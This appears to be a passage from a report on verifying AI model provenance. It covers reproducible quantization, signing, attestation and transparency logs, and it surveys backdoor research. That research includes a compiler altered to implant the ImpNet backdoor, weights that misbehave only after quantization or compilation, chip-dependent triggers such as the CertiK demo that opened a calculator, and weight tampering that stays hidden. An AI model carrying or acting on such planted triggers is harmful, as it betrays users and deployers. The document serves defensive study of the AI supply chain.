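Two missing details explained every mismatch. First, bartowski had stored some tensors more precisely than the standard setting does, and these choices were listed in the published file but not on the page. Second, the compiler on the Apple machine had fused multiplication and addition into one operation, which changes the rounding. This can change which of two nearly equal scales is chosen, and a different scale can change the numbers stored for the whole block. Copying the list of precisions from the suspect file gives its publisher a little freedom, but the checker still calculates every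 weight independently.

Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four of bartowski's models in this way. Seven matched completely on the PC and five on the Apple machine. The eighth came from an older version of the quantizer, whose compiled code depended on the processor of the machine that compiled it, and six attempts failed to reproduce it. Liu and Tsai also recalculated an importance matrix from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original, and using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply the matrix itself, not just a description of how they made it.

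These were favourable cases, since bartowski discloses more than most publishers. Among 198 of the most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, 19 pages gave the quantizer version, and none gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings. Debian's .buildinfo files record such details, but the GGUF format has no place for them.

Switching off fused arithmetic had almost no effect on quality. In one test, perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to switch it off by default was still open in September 2026.

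Exact repetition also worked in two other tests. Liu and Tsai converted one model from its developer's format and got a file identical, bit for bit, to bartowski's unquantized file. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a rebuilt 8-bit model that matched the original in all 196 layers. In an earlier attempt, one division was done in a different number format, which changed 6.42 percent of the weights, and the hashes did not match. Neither paper describes repeating a merge, but merging is simple arithmetic on a few files, so the same method should work if the developer lists the files, the formula and the number format.

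### Why a close match isn't enough

A checker who can't reproduce the build exactly might accept a file that is nearly right. Liu and Tsai measured how much an attacker could hide in such a file. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, switching fused arithmetic on or off changed 0.22 percent of the quantized weights, mostly by tiny amounts. A checker who doesn't know how the publisher built the file has to allow for larger differences, so an attacker could change about two million randomly chosen weights by one step each without the checker noticing.

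Random changes to the weights would achieve little, but Liu and Tsai also made small changes to the weights for a single word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all three of their statistical tests failed to detect the tampering. Comparing hashes would have caught it, and repeating a quantization takes little enough computation to make that comparison realistic.

### A compiler that adds a backdoor

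Compilation for a chip is the step most like Thompson's attack. Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, so that it added a backdoor called ImpNet to the models it compiled. The training data, the weights and the network's design were clean, so nobody could have found the backdoor by examining them. The compiled model gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contained the trigger, and its other answers didn't change. One text trigger was so unusual that it didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

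That experiment added about 600 lines of code to a program of several tens of thousands. Clifford and colleagues think that finding such code is impractical for anyone who doesn't already know what to look for. They advise people who use models for safety-critical work to reject ready-compiled models, and also proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. In *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a short summary of the work published on Light Blue Touchpaper, they ask for provenance for the whole chain, including the order of the training data.

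The software defences apply directly to this attack. If compilation is reproducible, a user can compile the same weights with a clean copy of TVM and compare the result with the suspect program. If every available copy of TVM might be corrupt, the user can rebuild TVM from source and use diverse double-compiling to test the ordinary compilers that build it.

### Honest tools and prepared weights

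An attacker can also leave the tools alone and prepare weights that change their behaviour when processed. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) made language models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after ordinary GGUF quantization. The attack worked on three models and nine types of quantization. In the most successful case, quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. The attack may take some skill to repeat. Liu and Tsai ran the published program on a smaller model in a preliminary test and didn't get a working backdoor.

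Compilation can have the same effect. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used three official, unmodified compilers. The trigger had no effect on their models before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing, but it worked every time once the models were compiled.

The compilers reorder arithmetic to save time, which isn't a malfunction in the usual sense, but it changed the models' outputs by a millionth or less in the researchers' tests. On 100 random inputs per model, these differences never changed the final answer. But Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which nobody had prepared for the attack, and in 31 of them found inputs that got a different answer after compilation. This shows that testing a model before compilation isn't quite the same as testing the compiled version. It doesn't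 mean that the 31 models have backdoors, because somebody has to plant a backdoor.

Repeating the quantization or compilation can't expose these attacks. The tool does what its source specifies, so every honest checker gets the same harmful result and reports a match. Testing the final file as well as the original does help. This should work quite well against Egashira and colleagues' attack, because quantization itself switches on the bad behaviour. It is less useful against Chen and colleagues' attack, because the tester would still have to find the trigger.

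### The same file on two chips

A model's behaviour may depend on the hardware that runs it as well as on the final file. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image-recognition networks so that they classified a chosen picture differently on two Nvidia GPUs. The attack succeeded at least about 94 percent of the time, except between two set-ups that always gave identical results. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance.

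In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated something similar with a language model. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers typed the same greeting into a coding assistant twice. The assistant opened the calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an Nvidia A100. An attacker would presumably choose a more harmful command. The two weight files had the same SHA-256 hash.

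These backdoors have limits. Möller and colleagues could rarely make one network misclassify five chosen pictures at once, and one step of further training on clean data removed at least 94 percent of the backdoors, though the retrained file no longer matches the developer's hash. Another remedy is to remove the differences between chips' outputs, so that an attacker can't use them as a trigger. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical outputs from a small Qwen model on an Apple and an AMD processor. Until such software is common, testers should use the type of chip on which the model will run.

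### Signing a model

Repeating a step shows that its output is right, but users also need to know which files the developer released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for this in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signing program lists the model's files with a hash for each, then signs the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. To check a model, the user's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list.

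The list should cover the weights and the other files that usually come with a model, including configuration files and a template that arranges a user's message before the model reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files that succeeds if the developer has signed only the weights. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs prevents the attack.

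NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of these is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but not how Meta trained the model.

Checking models lags behind signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to set up the checks by hand when they download a model to run, though Red Hat ships a tool that automates this on one common type of server system.

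Signatures also don't show that one version of a model was made from another. Suppose a developer signs the original weights, and somebody else quantizes them and signs the result. Both signatures would be valid even if the second file contained a backdoor.

### Signed claims about how a model was made

A developer can sign claims as well as files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about a file's hash, about the process and inputs that produced the file, and about its properties, such as a test score. These correspond roughly to the questions of whether a file is the one its maker released, whether it matches its source, and whether it is harmless. But every claim in the scheme ends with "as attested by identity A", so the user has to decide whether to trust A.

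The Coalition recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, and again on publication, because an insider could change it in between. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature can't reveal earlier changes.

The in-toto framework provides a common format for signed statements. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), each statement identifies one or more files and contains a claim and its type. OpenSSF model signatures use this format.

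SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a record of a software build should contain and how well the builder should protect it. Its Build track has three levels above zero. At level 1, a record exists, which helps mainly with mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so users can detect tampering after the build. At level 3, the service must also be hardened against tampering during the build, the kind of attack that hit SolarWinds. If an intruder gets in anyway, the service may sign a false record.

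Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign with an account they already have instead of a key they must protect for years. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the developer logs in, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and Sigstore then adds the signature to a public transparency log called Rekor. If a thief signs a model in a company's name, the company can find the entry in the log. But the log doesn't show which website supplied a particular copy.

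Someone on a security mailing list asked whether this made everyone depend on one central log. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verification*, agreed that it did but didn't consider it a major problem, because independent monitors and witnesses watch the log. The protection therefore depends on that monitoring.

A bill of materials lists the ingredients of a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with software and now also cover models and data sets. If a data set is found to contain poisoned documents, a company can search its lists for every model that used it. These lists could provide part of the ancestry record that would help trace hidden traits. However, neither format lets users verify the list cryptographically, as Sharif points out in a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and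 Machine Learning* offers a signed alternative, based on a standard for recording the origin of photos and videos. A fine-tuned model's record lists the base model and the new data as ingredients, and each checkpoint's record can list the previous checkpoint.

### Binding training claims to a model

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos combine several of these tools in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026). They start from the premise that developers make many claims about training but rarely tie them securely to the released model. A web page might describe last month's version, or a different model with a similar name.

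In their design, the developer records the data sets and their versions, the training program, the software environment, the main settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and the times and logs of the run. The developer writes these as in-toto statements, signs them through Sigstore, and includes the hash of the finished model so that nobody can move the claims to another file. A separate bill of materials covers the release, including the file format and the results of any security scans.

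The company that wants to use the model runs a program that checks all this and then admits the model, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. For example, the program would set aside an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when somebody opens the file.

Tan and colleagues' position paper has no results yet. They plan to measure how many attacks the checks catch and how much work they create, and they acknowledge that subtle backdoors may get through. A dishonest developer could also sign a false list of data sets. But a developer who signs a list that includes hashes of the data is committed to a precise claim, which an auditor could later test by repeating part of the run.

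Long chains of models will be harder to attest. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some services combine models and adapters at runtime, and that there is still no efficient way to bind evidence about training data to the models derived from it.

### When a chip signs the record

A secure chip can sign a record in place of the developer. It runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, then signs a statement of which program ran, on which inputs and with what result.

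Reproducible Builds (2026) describes Kettle, a system by André Arko and Amean Asad that builds software in this way. The signed record includes the source, the build tools and the hash of the output. Users can check that the signature came from a genuine chip, so they have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company that runs the build service. A company could use the same approach to show that it had quantized a secret model correctly.

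The signature doesn't show that the program was good. As Liu and Tsai point out, a chip can prove that an approved quantizer ran on the stated inputs, but somebody still has to approve the quantizer. That person needs to know that the program on the chip matches the source they reviewed. Kettle makes its system image reproducible so that anyone can rebuild it and work out what the chip should report.

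| Record | Who has to be trustworthy | Question it helps to answer | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signature | Whoever controls the signing key | Is this the file the maker released? | NVIDIA's model catalogue |
| Transparency log | The log's operator and the people who watch it | The same, by exposing false signatures | Sigstore's Rekor |
| in-toto statement | The signer | Depends on the claim | OpenSSF signatures and SLSA records |
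| SLSA build record | The build service | Does the file correspond to its stated source? | GitHub's signed records for software |
| Bill of materials | Whoever wrote the list | Part of the same question, by listing what went in | Mostly software inventories, some AI services |
| Secure-chip attestation | The chip's maker and whoever approved the program | Does the file correspond to its stated source? | Research systems such as Kettle |

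None of these records shows that a model is harmless. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against treating them as proof that a system is safe. A signed test score comes closest, but a model with a backdoor can score well even when the test is run and reported correctly.

### Attest or repeat?

Supporters of attestation can point out that a signature costs almost nothing and works for runs that nobody can repeat, including runs on private data and any run that the developer didn't make repeatable from the start. SLSA accepts repeated builds as one way to meet its requirements but doesn't make them mandatory, because a company with closed source code would have to show the code to several outsiders, which is often unacceptable, or maintain several independent in-house teams, which would probably cost too much. AI companies guard their training data at least as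 closely.

The argument for repeating the work is that an attester can lie, make a mistake or be hacked, and the signature will still be valid. Someone who repeats the work, or relies on independent rebuilders, doesn't need to trust the attester. Secure chips reduce the number of people who could cheat, but a flaw in one popular chip might let attackers forge records for many companies at once.

Liu and Tsai propose repeating the work wherever possible and using attestation for the rest. The person who quantizes a model would sign a list of everything that went into it, including the importance matrix and the build settings. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a transparency log, so ordinary users would only have to look up the result. A tool called ggufpacker already records the necessary details for the files it creates and checks that different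 machines get the same bits.

This order makes sense for quantization, because Liu and Tsai did nearly all their work on one Apple computer and one PC. It helps less with the training run itself, which few outsiders can afford to repeat in full. For training, users will usually have to rely on attestation, perhaps with checks of a few randomly chosen segments of the run. Those checks would also make the attestations more credible. The Coalition for Secure AI expects users to stop trusting a developer who signs a false claim, but that can only deter developers who think they might be caught.
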